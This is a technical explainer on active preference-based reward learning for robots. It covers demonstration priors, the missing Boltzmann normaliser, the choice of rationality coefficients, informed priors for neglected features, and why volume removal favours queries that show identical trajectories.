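# Choosing comparison questions after demonstrations have set a prior over rewards

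## The setting: learning reward weights from demonstrations and comparisons

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods by which a robot, or the software that trains it, learns what a person wants the robot to do. The learner shows the person two possible behaviours and asks which is better, choosing the behaviours so that it learns a lot from a few answers. Often the person first demonstrates the task one or more times. These demonstrations give the learner a rough idea of what the person wants, and the comparisons refine it. The methods exist because engineers find it hard to specify a goal that works in every situation. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

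Palan and colleagues ran their own tests on Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. They told 15 participants to bring the end of the arm as close as possible to a goal while keeping it low and clear of a block. These aims conflict, because a direct path may run close to the block and a path over the top lifts the arm. How much extra height to accept for more clearance is a matter of taste, so the learner has to learn it from the person.

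### Trajectories, features and reward weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is the finite sequence of states and actions in one complete arm movement. In the standard model, the robot's response to each action is fully predictable, so the starting state and the actions determine all the later states.

The learner describes each trajectory by a few measured quantities called features, Φ(ξ). The arm has three: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the block. A feature can also be a maximum or a count. In a simulated task where a robot tosses an object at baskets, the features include the object's greatest height and the number of flips it makes.

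The reward of a trajectory is then a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

The reward weights ω are unknown numbers that represent how much the person values each feature. Suppose someone's weights for goal distance, height and block distance are ω = (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4), with all distances in units of ten centimetres. Movement A has features (1, 3, 2.5), so its reward is −0.8 − 1.2 + 1.0 = −1.0. Movement B stays lower but further from the goal and closer to the block, with features (2, 1, 1.5) and a reward of −1.4. This person therefore prefers A by 0.4. We can also compute this from the feature difference ψ, which is the features of A minus those of B. Here ψ = (−1, 2, 1), so ω · ψ = 0.4.

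The model also limits the length of ω (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to at most 1. In the example, the length is 0.98. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) justify the limit in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by noting that ω and any positive multiple of ω rank all trajectories in the same order, so without a limit the learner would search through endless weight vectors that express the same preferences. Length still matters because shorter weights shrink every difference in reward, and in the model of human answers described below, smaller differences make answers less consistent.

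All of this depends on having the right features. If no feature measures jerkiness, no choice of ω can express a dislike of jerky movement. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a blog post from Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, calls the linear form a mild assumption because the features could themselves be outputs of a neural network. That is true, but the network would still have to produce the right features. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) lists the linear reward among the limitations of its method.

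### What each kind of evidence offers

A demonstration is a whole trajectory that the person produces, for instance by steering the arm from a keyboard or pushing it through the motion by hand. A single demonstration gives information about every feature, such as roughly how low, how close and how cautious the person wants the arm to be. But arms with many joints are hard to steer, and the controls often have fewer degrees of freedom than the robot. One of the Fetch participants wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot," and several others made similar remarks. Demonstrations therefore reflect both the person's preferences and their ability to control the robot.

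A comparison query requires much less of the person than a demonstration. The person watches two trajectories (sometimes more) and picks one, judging the robot's behaviour directly without having to steer it. Stanford ILIAD contrast this with asking for a score, since few people could reliably rate a grasp from 0 to 10, but most can say which of two grasps they liked better.

The price is that one answer says little. To put a number on it, these papers use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

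H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while an answer that the learner expects with 90% confidence has only 0.47 bits. Two possible answers can never have more than 1 bit between them, so 1 bit is also the most that a two-way comparison can teach. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for these methods, give the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down: however much the two clips differ, the choice between them yields at most one bit. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely weight vectors takes about 10 bits, hence at least ten comparisons, and that only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and the person never makes a mistake.

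In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues infer from this limit that a comparison is much less informative than a demonstration. That follows only if demonstrations provide much more information than the most a comparison can provide, and a clumsy reach by someone struggling with the controls may provide little.

### From answers to a belief

The learner's knowledge at any moment is its belief, a probability distribution over reward weights. To revise the belief after an answer, it needs a choice model: the probability of each answer, given the weights and the options. The usual one is the softmax. For a query Q,

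P(ξₖ | Q, ω) = exp(β R(ξₖ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ)), summing over all ξ in Q

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's answers follow their reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. Most of the experiments leave β out of the choice model for comparisons, which amounts to setting it to 1. With two options the formula shortens to 1 / (1 + exp(−β ω · ψ)), so only the feature difference ψ matters. The person in the example, who prefers A by 0.4, picks A about 60% of the time. If the features were in centimetres and the weights stayed the same, the person would prefer A by 4 and pick it about 98% of the time. Choosing a scale for the features therefore implicitly assumes how reliably people answer.

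Bayes' rule then turns an answer qᵢ to the query Qᵢ into a new belief:

bⁱ⁺¹(ω) ∝ P(qᵢ | Qᵢ, ω) · bⁱ(ω)

Each answer shifts probability toward the weights that made it likely. The rule assumes that answers are independent given ω, which leaves out fatigue and changes of mind. The demonstration prior b⁰ is the belief after the demonstrations and before the first comparison. The learner obtains it by the same rule, using a model of how likely a person with weights ω is to give each demonstration.

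Suppose only two candidates remain, the weights above and a rival ω′ = (−0.4, −0.8, 0.4) that puts more weight on height. Each has probability one half. The rival predicts A with probability 0.31. If the person picks A, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.31), about 66%. The entropy of the belief falls from 1 bit to 0.93. This reduction of 0.07 bits is far below the one-bit maximum because the two options have fairly similar rewards under both candidates. Questions should be chosen with care because an answer can provide much less information than the maximum.

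Real weights vary continuously, and after a dozen answers the belief has no convenient closed form, so the learner represents it with a set of samples, usually drawn with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Starting at some ω, the algorithm proposes a small random step. It accepts the step if the new point is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new point's probability divided by the current point's. Over many steps, it visits each region in proportion to the region's probability. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, it doesn't need the constant omitted by the ∝ sign. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples with an adaptive variant, and speed up the sampling by replacing the two-option softmax with min(1, exp(ω · ψ)), which takes less computation. The learner can then estimate any average over the belief by averaging over the samples.

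In simulations, where the experimenters set the true weights ω* themselves, they can check how close the samples come. The weight-alignment score m is the average cosine similarity between the sampled weights and the true ones:

m = (1/M) Σ (ω* · ω) / (‖ω*‖ ‖ω‖), summing over the M samples

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a belief spread evenly over all directions scores 0. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the two samples are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then m = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. Bıyık and Sadigh average the samples first and take the cosine of the mean vector, which gives 0.89 for the same two samples, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. A more serious weakness is that the score counts an error in ω even when the error doesn't change which trajectory is best. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) acknowledges that researchers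 have found drawbacks in the score and adds a second measure, how well the learned model predicts comparisons held back from training.

### Why the learner plans only one question ahead

Ideally, the learner would plan all its questions in advance. The plan would have to branch, because the best second question depends on the first answer. A plan for 15 two-way questions must specify 32,767 questions, each of which could compare any pair of trajectories.

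Bıyık and colleagues, in the 2020 article, say that planning an adaptive sequence is NP-hard in general, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They cite Ailon (2010), *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, but that paper's NP-hard problem is a different one, in which all the pairwise labels are already available and the task is to find the order of items that contradicts the fewest of them. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, provide better support. They consider a learner that must identify a hypothesis through a series of tests, and report that finding the most efficient plan is NP-hard and that even approximating it well is hard.

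The learner therefore chooses queries greedily. It picks the best next query, gets the answer, updates its belief and repeats. Golovin and colleagues quote a bound showing that, when answers contain no noise, a greedy halving rule needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many queries as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about 8.

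People's answers are noisy, so the guarantee no longer holds. With noise, one hypothesis can produce many different patterns of answers, and the learner needs to know only which group a pattern belongs to. Golovin and colleagues construct a case with n patterns in two groups where one well-chosen test identifies the group, but the halving rule may need n/2 tests on average because it rates every test equally.

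*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) stated a theorem that choosing comparison queries greedily by mutual information comes close to the best possible sequence. The longer 2020 article drops this claim, explaining that mutual information lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that a question's expected benefit never grows as answers come in. An older guarantee does hold for volume removal, but it concerns the amount of unnormalised probability removed, which is a poor measure of how much the learner has learned. The case for greedy selection in this setting is therefore mainly experimental.

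### How the method took shape

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach that later work followed. Its learner used optimisation to construct trajectories that obeyed the system's physics, which is called query synthesis, and chose the pair expected to remove the most volume from its belief over reward weights. In a driving simulator, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not synthesise them.

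The learner still began with no information about what the person wanted, and used its first questions to find the right region of reward weights. Palan and colleagues proposed using demonstrations to find that region, and called the combined method DemPref. Later in 2019, Bıyık and colleagues showed that volume removal can favour useless questions, and replaced it with mutual information. The 2020 article combined the two advances, using demonstrations first and then choosing questions by mutual information. A revised version appeared in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2021.

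Work from 2026 keeps most of this design. *CRED* (2026) still selects comparisons by mutual information, but varies the environment as well as the trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient in each query, to model which features the person attends to when answering.

In the Fetch study, participants using DemPref each gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. Training took them about half an hour.

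1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the learner computes their features.
2. Starting from a uniform distribution over all ω of length at most 1, the learner raises the probability of weights that explain the demonstrations well. The result is the demonstration prior.
3. The learner draws a set of samples from its current belief.
4. Using the samples, it searches for the query with the highest score under its objective, either volume removal or mutual information. In versions that put a price on the person's time, it stops here if the best query is worth less than it costs.
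5. The person watches the trajectories and picks one.
6. The learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule and returns to step 3.

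## Turning demonstrations into a prior, and how that prior can mislead

Before the first comparison, the learner has only the demonstrations and a rule for turning them into a prior over rewards. Palan and colleagues derived a one-line rule that takes almost no computation, but it omits a term that depends on the reward weights. Without that term, a good demonstration can count as evidence for the wrong preferences.

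### Deriving the prior

The derivation starts from a model of the demonstrator. It is the softmax again, except that the person now chooses among all possible trajectories instead of two. The probability of a demonstration ξᴰ grows exponentially with its reward:

P(ξᴰ | ω) ∝ exp(β ω · Φ(ξᴰ))

Researchers call this the Boltzmann model. Here β is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, which the designer sets separately from the one for comparisons.

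When there are several demonstrations, Palan and colleagues assume that, given ω, the person produces each one without regard to the others. The probabilities then multiply, which adds the exponents. Bayes' rule multiplies the result by the starting belief, which is uniform over the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most 1. A uniform belief is constant inside the ball, so it changes nothing there, and the demonstration prior is

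b⁰(ω) ∝ exp(β ω · ΣΦ(ξᴰ)), for ‖ω‖ ≤ 1

The sum runs over the demonstrations. Suppose β times the length of this feature sum is 1. A weight vector of length 1 that points along the sum has an exponent of 1, and the opposite vector has an exponent of −1. The first is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second, which is a mild preference. If there are three features and the person's true weights point exactly along the sum, samples from this prior have a weight-alignment score of only about 0.24.

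If the person gives the same demonstration three times, the exponents triple, the ratio rises to e⁶ ≈ 403, and the alignment score rises to about 0.59. The learner becomes just as confident if the person made the same mistake three times, because it assumes the demonstrations are independent and counts each repeat as new evidence.

### The missing normaliser

The ∝ sign in the Boltzmann model hides a division. To be a probability, exp(β ω · Φ(ξᴰ)) must be divided by its total over every trajectory the person could have produced:

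Z(ω) = ∫ exp(β ω · Φ(ξ)) dξ

For a fixed ω, this normaliser is the same for all trajectories, so we can ignore it when asking which demonstration is likeliest. The learner has the opposite problem. Its demonstrations are fixed and it must compare different values of ω, for which Z differs. With L demonstrations, the correct prior is

b⁰(ω) ∝ exp(β ω · ΣΦ(ξᴰ)) / Z(ω)ᴸ

The arm movements from the previous section show how much this can matter. Movement A has features (1, 3, 2.5) for goal distance, height and block distance, and movement B has (2, 1, 1.5). Suppose these are the only two possible movements, β is 1, and a person with weights (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4) demonstrates A, which is better under those weights. A's reward is −1.0 under the person's weights and +1.0 under the opposite weights (0.8, 0.4, −0.4). The short formula therefore makes the opposite weights 7.4 times as probable as the true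 ones, as if the person wanted the arm high up, far from the goal and close to the block. The full likelihood compares A with B. The probability of demonstrating A is 0.60 under the true weights and 0.40 under the opposite weights, so the evidence favours the true weights by about 3 to 2.

The short formula fails here because its result depends on where each feature's scale starts. Every movement has a positive goal distance and a positive height, so every demonstration counts as evidence that the person likes both to be large. Measuring height from the floor instead of from a table 70 centimetres high makes this worse by adding 7 units to every height. The extra 7 cancels in the feature difference ψ, so no comparison changes, but each demonstration now favours a height weight of 0.4 over one of −0.4 by an extra factor of e^5.6 ≈ 270.

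In the full likelihood, adding a constant vector c to all features multiplies both the numerator and Z(ω) by exp(β ω · c), so the change cancels. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) prove this invariance in *Inverse Reward Design*, which studies the related problem of inferring what a designer wanted from the reward function they wrote. They describe the normaliser as a form of calibration, since weights do not gain likelihood just by raising the reward of every trajectory.

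A partial fix that takes little computation is to subtract the average features of all possible trajectories before applying the short formula. When β is small, log Z(ω) is close to a constant plus β times the reward of those average features, so the subtraction removes most of the error. In the example, the average is (1.5, 2, 2). Movement A becomes (−0.5, 1, 0.5), and the odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the true weights, as they should be. The approximation gets worse as β grows.

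In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) worked out when a learner can drop the normaliser, Z. They state that if the reward is linear and all weight vectors have length 1, Z is constant only when the feature vectors of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred at zero. That is slightly too strict, since Z would also be constant if the trajectories were spread evenly through a filled ball, but real features rarely have either shape. DemPref also allows weight vectors shorter than 1, and Z then varies with their length even on a sphere.

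In their example, a robot must learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. They chose rewards that make every angle score worse under the horizontal goal than under the vertical one. If a person holds the cup exactly horizontal and β = 1, a learner that ignores the normaliser gives the horizontal goal a probability of 3%, while a learner that computes the normaliser exactly gives it 95%.

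Hoegerman and Losey then simulated 100 people per task teaching a robot to push a box, close a door and pour coffee. Each person gave three demonstrations. Ignoring the normaliser Z produced the largest error in all three tasks. Estimating Z by averaging over randomly sampled trajectories did better, as did replacing it with the value for the best trajectory. In their analysis, the average suits noisy demonstrators and the best trajectory suits nearly perfect ones.

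The most accurate method was double Metropolis–Hastings. Each time the sampler proposes new weights ω′, it also generates an artificial demonstration of the kind a person with those weights would give. It then checks whether the real demonstration's reward exceeds the artificial one's by more under ω′ than under the current weights. This check uses only the difference between the two demonstrations' features, so the normaliser and any constant added to the features cancel. In the cup example, the method took about 20% longer than the other approximations.

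Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the older method on which Palan and colleagues say they built, keeps a normaliser by treating a demonstration as a series of separate choices. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write the probability of the person's action at each state as a softmax over the available actions. Each action's score is its Q-value, roughly the total reward the person can expect after taking it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the probability of the environment moving from one state to the next cancels because it doesn't depend on the reward, but the sums over actions have to stay in the likelihood.

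Q-values change with the reward, so the learner must solve a planning problem for every ω it considers, whereas the short formula needs only one dot product. Designers can use either approach in APReL, a library by Bıyık and colleagues that lets them supply their own model of the demonstrator.

### What a demonstration leaves open

Suppose the designer has centred the features, and the person demonstrates a movement that is one unit closer to the goal than average, one unit lower and one unit further from the block. Its features are (−1, −1, 1). The weights (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4) give this movement a reward of 1.6, and so do the weights (−0.4, −0.8, 0.4), which emphasise height more. Under the short formula, the two sets of weights are equally probable after the demonstration, however large β is. Reversing the signs of either set gives the movement a reward of −1.6, and at β = 1 the reversed weights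 are about 25 times less probable.

The demonstration therefore shows that the person wants the arm close to the goal, low and clear of the block, but not how they weigh these aims against each other. In general, the short formula changes the belief only along the direction of the feature sum. With three features, the belief stays as uncertain as before along the two perpendicular directions, so the later comparisons have to address those. Comparing movements A and B would help because the first candidate ranks A higher and the rival ranks B higher.

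More demonstrations don't necessarily provide information about more directions, because the formula uses only the sum of their features. Three movements at heights of 1, 3 and 5 give the same prior as three movements at a height of 3, if their other features match. The same is true of the full likelihood, because Z depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their content. Yet a person who keeps the height at 3 probably cares more about height than one who lets it vary.

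Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, make use of this spread. Their example is a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they couldn't attend to everything at once. To express the difference, the researchers replace the single β with one for each feature:

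P(ξᴰ | ω) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ ωᵢ Φᵢ(ξᴰ))

If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations are equally likely for every value of ωᵢ, so they contain no information about that weight. The demonstrations look the same if ωᵢ itself is near zero. Further analysis can't separate the two cases, so the learner has to ask. A learner using the ordinary prior, with one β for all features, can't represent this ambiguity and interprets the careless distances to the laptop as evidence of what the person wants.

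### Choosing β for demonstrations

In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues use β = 0.02 for demonstrations by default, against an implied value of 1 for comparisons, so a unit of reward counts one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a comparison answer. They raise β to 0.2 in one experiment, where the demonstration was the best trajectory in a prepared set. No human controlled the robot to produce it, so it contained no control errors.

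These values of β are hard to interpret without the scale of the features. If the feature sum has a length of 50, β = 0.02 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for the favoured direction over its opposite, while β = 0.2 gives odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1.

With the short formula, a large β can produce a confident mistake even when the demonstration is flawless, although in theory a perfect demonstrator calls for an infinite β. As β grows, the belief concentrates on weights that point along the feature sum, and a person's true weights seldom do. For example, a driver might care a great deal about staying in the middle of the lane and do so perfectly. The distance from the lane centre is then zero, so this feature adds nothing to the exponent, and the prior concentrates on weights that ignore it. With the normaliser, the same drive would be strong evidence that the driver cares about staying centred,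 because most other drives would have strayed. A low β therefore guards against the formula's error as well as the person's.

Ghosal and colleagues use normalised likelihoods to give a more general argument for erring towards a low β, even though too low a β slows learning. If the person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation whatever β the learner assumes. But if the person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so too high a β can lead the learner to rule it out. For example, a demonstration that falls 2 units of reward short of the best has a likelihood of at most 0.14 under the true reward when β = 1, and at most 0.00005 when β = 5.

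Their simulations in small grid worlds supported this. When the simulated people were noisy, assuming β = 1 led to clearly worse rewards than estimating β from data, and underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. To estimate β, the researchers asked for feedback on rewards that the learner already knew. With five responses for each of four such rewards, the learner performed about as well as it did when given the true β.

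They repeated the test with seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Using the estimated β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The weak point is the calibration, which requires people to demonstrate an assigned goal. They may do that more or less skilfully than they pursue their own goals. A single β also can't capture every kind of error. Estimating it brought no improvement for simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

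### One demonstration or three

Palan and colleagues tested how the number of demonstrations affects learning in three simulated domains. In Driver, a car travels down a highway, and the features are its speed, heading, and distances from the lane centre and other cars. In Lunar Lander, a craft has to reach a landing pad, and the features are its angle, velocity and distance from the pad. Fetch Reach is a simulated version of the arm task.

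In each domain the researchers set the true weights by hand, and a planning algorithm produced demonstrations by optimising for them. The learner started with zero, one or three demonstrations, then used volume removal to choose 25 comparison questions, which a simulated person answered. The researchers ran each condition eight times.

One demonstration clearly sped up learning in all three domains, at least halving the comparisons needed to reach a given alignment score. So the short formula can work well when the prior is weak enough. Three demonstrations gave mixed results:

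- In Lunar Lander, three were significantly better than one.
- In Driver, three were better only during the first ten comparisons.
- In Fetch Reach, three were worse than one, though still better than none.

Palan and colleagues attribute the Fetch result to poor demonstrations. They argue that good demonstrations are harder to produce for an arm, and that three poor ones concentrate the prior further from the true weights than one does. This is plausible, but a planner produced these demonstrations, not a person at the controls, so they would be poor only if the planner failed to find good movements. The missing normaliser could produce the same pattern even with good demonstrations, because using three triples the exponent and concentrates the belief around a direction that may be wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it had only eight runs.

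The researchers advise using a single demonstration, which helped in every domain. In the later article, Bıyık and colleagues list the harm from too many demonstrations as a limitation of DemPref and leave the best number as an open question.

The study with the physical Fetch robot gives a further hint of what overconfidence looks like. Each participant trained the robot with DemPref and also by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and no comparisons. Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone didn't reach for the goal. In several cases the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the block that, in one of the two test layouts, where the block was closer to the robot than in training, staying away from it was worth more than reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues call this overfitting to the training layout. An unnormalised prior over raw distances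 could have the same effect, since it increases the weight on every distance, including the distance to the goal, but the study doesn't establish which was responsible. The problem was much less pronounced in the robots trained with DemPref.

### How a wrong prior distorts the questions

A wrong prior shifts the learner's starting estimate and also affects which questions it asks, so the comparisons may not correct the error at a steady pace. A query scores poorly if almost all the samples from the current belief predict the same answer.

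Suppose two candidates remain, the true weights and a wrong alternative, and one query would identify the true weights because the two candidates predict different answers with certainty. The learner expects to gain 0.53 bits from this query if the prior favours the wrong candidate by 7.4 to 1, but only 0.025 bits if three misleading demonstrations have raised the odds to 403 to 1. Even the weak question from the previous section, with an average gain of about 0.06 bits, would then rank above the query that exposes the mistake. Out of 1,000 samples, only two or three would represent the true weights, and if none happened to, the learner would estimate the query's gain as zero.

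The wrong prior also makes the mistake take longer to correct once the learner does ask questions. People's answers are noisy, so suppose each one is three times as likely under the true weights as under the rival. Overturning odds of 7.4 to 1 against the true weights then takes two answers, while overturning odds of 403 to 1 takes six.

A wrong β can have a similar effect. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a learner that could request a demonstration, a comparison or a signal to stop the robot. In one case, the simulated people gave very noisy demonstrations and very reliable comparisons. Using the correct β to choose what to request was particularly important there, because a learner that used the same default β for every type of feedback underestimated how much it could gain from comparisons. When demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and the default βs were all too high, the β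 used to interpret the feedback had a significant effect.

Lowering β and using fewer demonstrations are the simplest remedies. In the short formula they have the same effect, since three identical demonstrations at a third of the original β give exactly the same prior as one demonstration at the original β. Both weaken the whole prior, including the parts that were right. Another option is to keep the demonstration as one of the possible answers in later queries, which Palan and colleagues found most useful when the demonstration was poor.

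### Flattening the prior on neglected features

A more selective remedy is to trust the demonstrations on some features and disregard them on others. To identify these features, Merker and colleagues measure how much each one varies across the demonstrations. Because what counts as a large variation differs by feature, they simulate trajectories from agents that pursue a feature and from agents that ignore it, then check which group the person's demonstrations resemble. A language model helps exclude features irrelevant to the task. In their first paper, the robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

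This gives the hardest part of the job back to someone who has already struggled with it. The same researchers later proposed using comparisons instead, in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their learner first samples from the ordinary demonstration prior and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the samples. It then edits the Gaussian according to the type of feature:

- For features that the person controlled consistently, it keeps the estimate and its uncertainty.
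- For relevant features that the person neglected, it makes the distribution flat, so that only the comparisons can set these weights.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the weights on zero. A language model votes ten times on whether the feature matters, and the more votes against it, the more tightly the prior holds its weight near zero.

The researchers call the result the informed prior. The learner still chooses comparisons by mutual information, which is how much it expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its belief. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the highest-scoring comparisons tend to be about them. A flat prior on a neglected feature is suitable whether the person neglected it by accident or doesn't care about it, because the answers can show which is true.

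In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, with a person nearby in both scenes. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations each, with β set to zero for one or two relevant features. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of scene and neglected features with five random seeds. They measured success by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learner ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

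The informed prior beat the standard demonstration prior by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

Several control conditions help show where the gain came from. Replacing the standard prior with an unedited Gaussian made results worse, so the Gaussian form wasn't responsible. Suppressing only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full method. Another version kept the standard prior but chose the queries that would reveal most about the neglected features. It also learned more slowly than the informed prior, which suggests that asking about the right features isn't enough while the belief still contains misleading evidence about them.

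Twelve people then answered comparisons in the coffee scene. The researchers varied whether the learner used the informed prior and whether participants received an explanation of which feature the learner was uncertain about. Each participant went through all four combinations, answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The informed prior on its own made no difference to how demanding people found the work, but the explanations reduced their average workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

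The study tests the informed prior under favourable conditions. A simulated demonstrator supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants, the learner received the correct list of neglected features, and the researchers told participants which goals to pursue. The results therefore show what the prior can do when the learner knows which features were neglected. In the simulations, the learner had to infer this itself, and it sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then discarded good evidence and started from a worse estimate, which it had to correct through comparisons.

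The explanations also had a drawback. When the simulated demonstrator had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The simulated people considered only the feature the robot had named, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. Some human participants noticed the same problem, including one who wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

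The researchers also ran the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard prior still produced paths much closer to it than the informed prior did, even after ten comparisons. The same happened with the stove. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar results, partly because blade direction varied so much across the prepared trajectories that even random comparisons were informative about it.

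The diagnosis needs several demonstrations because it measures the spread between them. Someone who follows the advice to give only one, as the DemPref participants did, can't use this remedy unless the learner can find out another way what that person neglected.

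## Volume removal and why it can choose useless questions

After the demonstrations set a prior over rewards, the learner needs a way to score the questions it could ask next. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which measures how much probability mass an answer would remove from the learner's belief. This works well if people never make mistakes. But under the usual model of noisy answers, a question that shows the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score, whatever prior the demonstrations set.

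### Cutting away probability mass

Suppose first that the person always picks the better option. If they choose A over B, then ω · ψ must be positive, so the learner can discard every weight vector for which it is negative. The vectors with ω · ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer removes everything on one side of it. The learner doesn't know beforehand which side that will be. If 90% of the belief lies on one side, the answer will probably remove only the other 10%. If the boundary splits the belief in half, either answer removes half.

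Real people make mistakes, so the learner can't discard one side outright. Instead, it applies Bayes' rule and multiplies the belief at each ω by P(q | Q, ω). Before normalisation rescales the total to 1, the total is less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed:

∫ [b(ω) − b(ω) P(q | Q, ω)] dω = 1 − p(q)

Here p(q) is the average of P(q | Q, ω) over the belief, which is the probability the learner assigned to answer q before asking. An answer with probability 0.9 removes 0.1 of the volume, and the other answer removes 0.9.

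### The two published forms

The learner has to score a query before it knows the answer. Bıyık and Sadigh credit the 2017 paper with a cautious rule that scores each query by the answer that would remove the least:

max over Q of min over q of [1 − p(q)]

In later papers, Bıyık and colleagues instead take the expected volume, weighting each answer by its probability:

max over Q of Σ p(q) [1 − p(q)] = max over Q of [1 − Σ p(q)²]

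The learner estimates p(q) by averaging P(q | Q, ω) over its M samples. Since M is the same for every query, it can skip the division and choose the query that minimises

Σ_q (Σ_ω P(q | Q, ω))²

For a query with two options, let p be the probability of the first answer. The cautious score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the expected score is 2p(1 − p). Both increase as p approaches one half, so they rank all pairs in the same order. Bıyık's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), proves this equivalence. For pairs, volume removal is therefore the same as uncertainty sampling, the general strategy of asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

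With three options, the two forms can rank queries differently. Suppose one query has answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. The cautious form ranks the first query higher, by 0.5 to 0.45, while the expected form ranks the second higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. Both forms give their highest score when all the answers are equally probable, which is why they can choose useless questions.

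### Why identical options get the highest score

Bıyık and colleagues identified the fault in *Asking Easy Questions*. The proof takes two steps. First, the probabilities of the K answers sum to 1, so

Σ (p(q) − 1/K)² = Σ p(q)² − 1/K

The left side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Therefore Σ p(q)² is at least 1/K, and the expected volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K. A query reaches this bound exactly when every answer has probability 1/K.

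Second, suppose all K options are the same trajectory. They have the same reward under any ω, so the softmax gives each probability 1/K. The average over any belief is also 1/K, so the query reaches the bound. The cautious form gives it the same top score, since every answer removes 1 − 1/K.

The person's answer to a query showing K copies of one trajectory gives the learner no information, because it multiplies the belief by 1/K everywhere and normalisation then restores the belief exactly. Volume removal still scores such a query highly because it measures the mass before normalisation, so halving the weight of every candidate counts as much as eliminating half the candidates. Showing more copies even raises the score. Six copies score 0.83, while no comparison of two different trajectories can score more than 0.5.

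The proof places no condition on the belief, so the theorem holds for both a uniform belief and one based on demonstrations. A similar result holds for nearly identical trajectories. If β is 1 and the difference between their features has length 0.2 or less, the softmax probability is within 0.05 of one half for every allowed ω. Such a pair therefore scores at least 0.495 out of a possible 0.5, whatever the person has demonstrated.

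A demonstration prior does help in another way, by breaking a symmetry. Under a uniform belief over the unit ball, each ω is as probable as −ω, so every pair of trajectories has p = 0.5 and gets the top score. Volume removal then gives the learner no basis for choosing its first question. With a demonstration prior, under the short formula from the previous section, the pairs with the top score are exactly those whose ψ lies in the directions that the demonstrations left open. But the top score doesn't depend on the length of ψ, and pairs with ψ = 0, whose options have identical features, also get it.

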